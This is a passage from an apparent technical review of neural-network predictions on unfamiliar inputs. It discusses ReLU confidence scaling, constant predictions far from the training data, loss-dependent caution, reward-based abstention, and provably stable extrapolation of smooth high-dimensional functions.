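The same network can therefore give cautious or near-certain predictions, depending on the size of the input. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. In the four-layer example, confidence in the unfamiliar input was 80%, but making that input ten times larger raises the logit difference from 1.4 to 14 and confidence to 99.9999%. Poor alignment doesn't prevent near-certainty, but it means that the unfamiliar input must be 3.6 times as large as the familiar one to reach the same confidence. This scaling is also why the theorem of Kang and colleagues requires inputs of limited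 length.

*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the results differently. It limits the claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation, and notes that softmax probabilities are bounded. But softmax does not by itself make a classifier cautious, because the bound still allows a probability of 100%. Normalisation does not fully explain the caution either, because features also shrank in the networks without it.

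Ziomek and colleagues suggest another reason growth may be hard to see in high dimensions. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of an infinitely wide ReLU network is then nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, and most unfamiliar inputs may be that size. Their proof of unbounded growth also uses training inputs that point in similar directions, while random high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other.

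The experiments of Kang and colleagues, like the ray theorem, do not establish how networks behave in the gaps between groups of training data. An unfamiliar photograph may lie in such a gap or beyond all the training images, and the OOD score does not distinguish these cases.

### A constant prediction need not be cautious

A prediction that becomes constant far from the data can still be confident. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that a ReLU classifier's prediction also settles at a constant there, normally near-certainty in one class.

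*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes another way predictions can become constant, in a transformer that makes predictions for tables of data. If a query is so unfamiliar that the network attends about equally to all the reference data, the query no longer affects the result. The proof assumes this equal attention. All such queries then receive the same prediction, and accuracy on them equals the share that happen to belong to the predicted class.

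The optimal constant solution is cautious only if the loss makes it cautious. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, the constant for cross-entropy gives every unfamiliar scan a 95% probability of being healthy. With squared error, the constant is the average training target, which gives no warning that the input is unfamiliar. *Exactness at Inference* argues that a plausible average can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong prediction because it causes less suspicion.

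A predicted variance helps only if the unfamiliar targets resemble the training targets. For y = x² with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, the constant prediction is 3, with an error bar of 2.7. At x = 10 the true value is 100, which is 36 error bars from the prediction.

Kang and colleagues used the dependence on the loss to make networks more cautious. In their selective classification task, a model could name a class or abstain. A correct class earned a reward of +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. They trained one network with squared error to predict the reward for each option, and then chose the option with the highest prediction. For ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

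$$0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times(-4) = -3.5.$$

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that predicts these averages will abstain. On four image datasets, this network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label during training. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network outperformed the classifier by a growing margin as the images became less familiar.

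If the penalty for naming a wrong class were only 0.1, the average reward for naming a class would be +0.01, and the same constant would favour guessing.

The comparison also didn't give the ordinary classifier a confidence threshold. With these rewards, naming a class is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 80%, so a user could tell the classifier to abstain below that. Kang and colleagues also included a classifier with such a threshold, but they calibrated it on the unfamiliar test data to show the best achievable result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether predicting rewards is better than applying the 80% threshold to an ordinary classifier's own confidence.

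### When extrapolation can be accurate

High-dimensional inputs do not always lead to a constant prediction. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies functions that a model can extrapolate accurately. The training inputs fill a box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and the test inputs can come from anywhere in a larger box. The functions must be holomorphic (analytic when the inputs are complex numbers) over a large enough region.

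With one input, small errors inside the training interval can grow enormously outside it. For a polynomial of degree n, the error at a distance ω from zero can be larger by a factor of up to about

$$n\,\big(\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1}\big)^n.$$

At ω = 1.25, the number in brackets is 2, so a polynomial of degree 10 can magnify an error about 10,000 times. Lower degrees are more stable but fit less well.

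Many scientific models have a large number of inputs and vary very smoothly with most of them. Adcock and colleagues proved that extrapolation can then be stable, and can extend further along the smoother inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors and noise, the worst error in the larger box falls as m^(1−1/p), where m is the number of training points and p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2, ten times as much data reduces the error about tenfold. The error falls faster when p is smaller, but a smaller p requires a smoother function.

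In one experiment, polynomials fitted to a function of 32 inputs kept improving with more data even when the test box extended to 1.8 in every direction. The training box fills only about seven billionths of that box's volume. The theory guaranteed improvement only up to about 1.34.

They also trained ordinary 15-layer tanh networks on a six-input model of an electrical circuit. Training on ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5 inside the training box and about 1.5 when the test box extended to 1.3. If the networks had returned the average target outside the training box, more data would have made little difference there.

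The guarantee for neural networks applies to specially constructed networks whose design depends on the size of the test box, not to the ordinary networks in the experiments. It also assumes that the function is smooth outside the training box.
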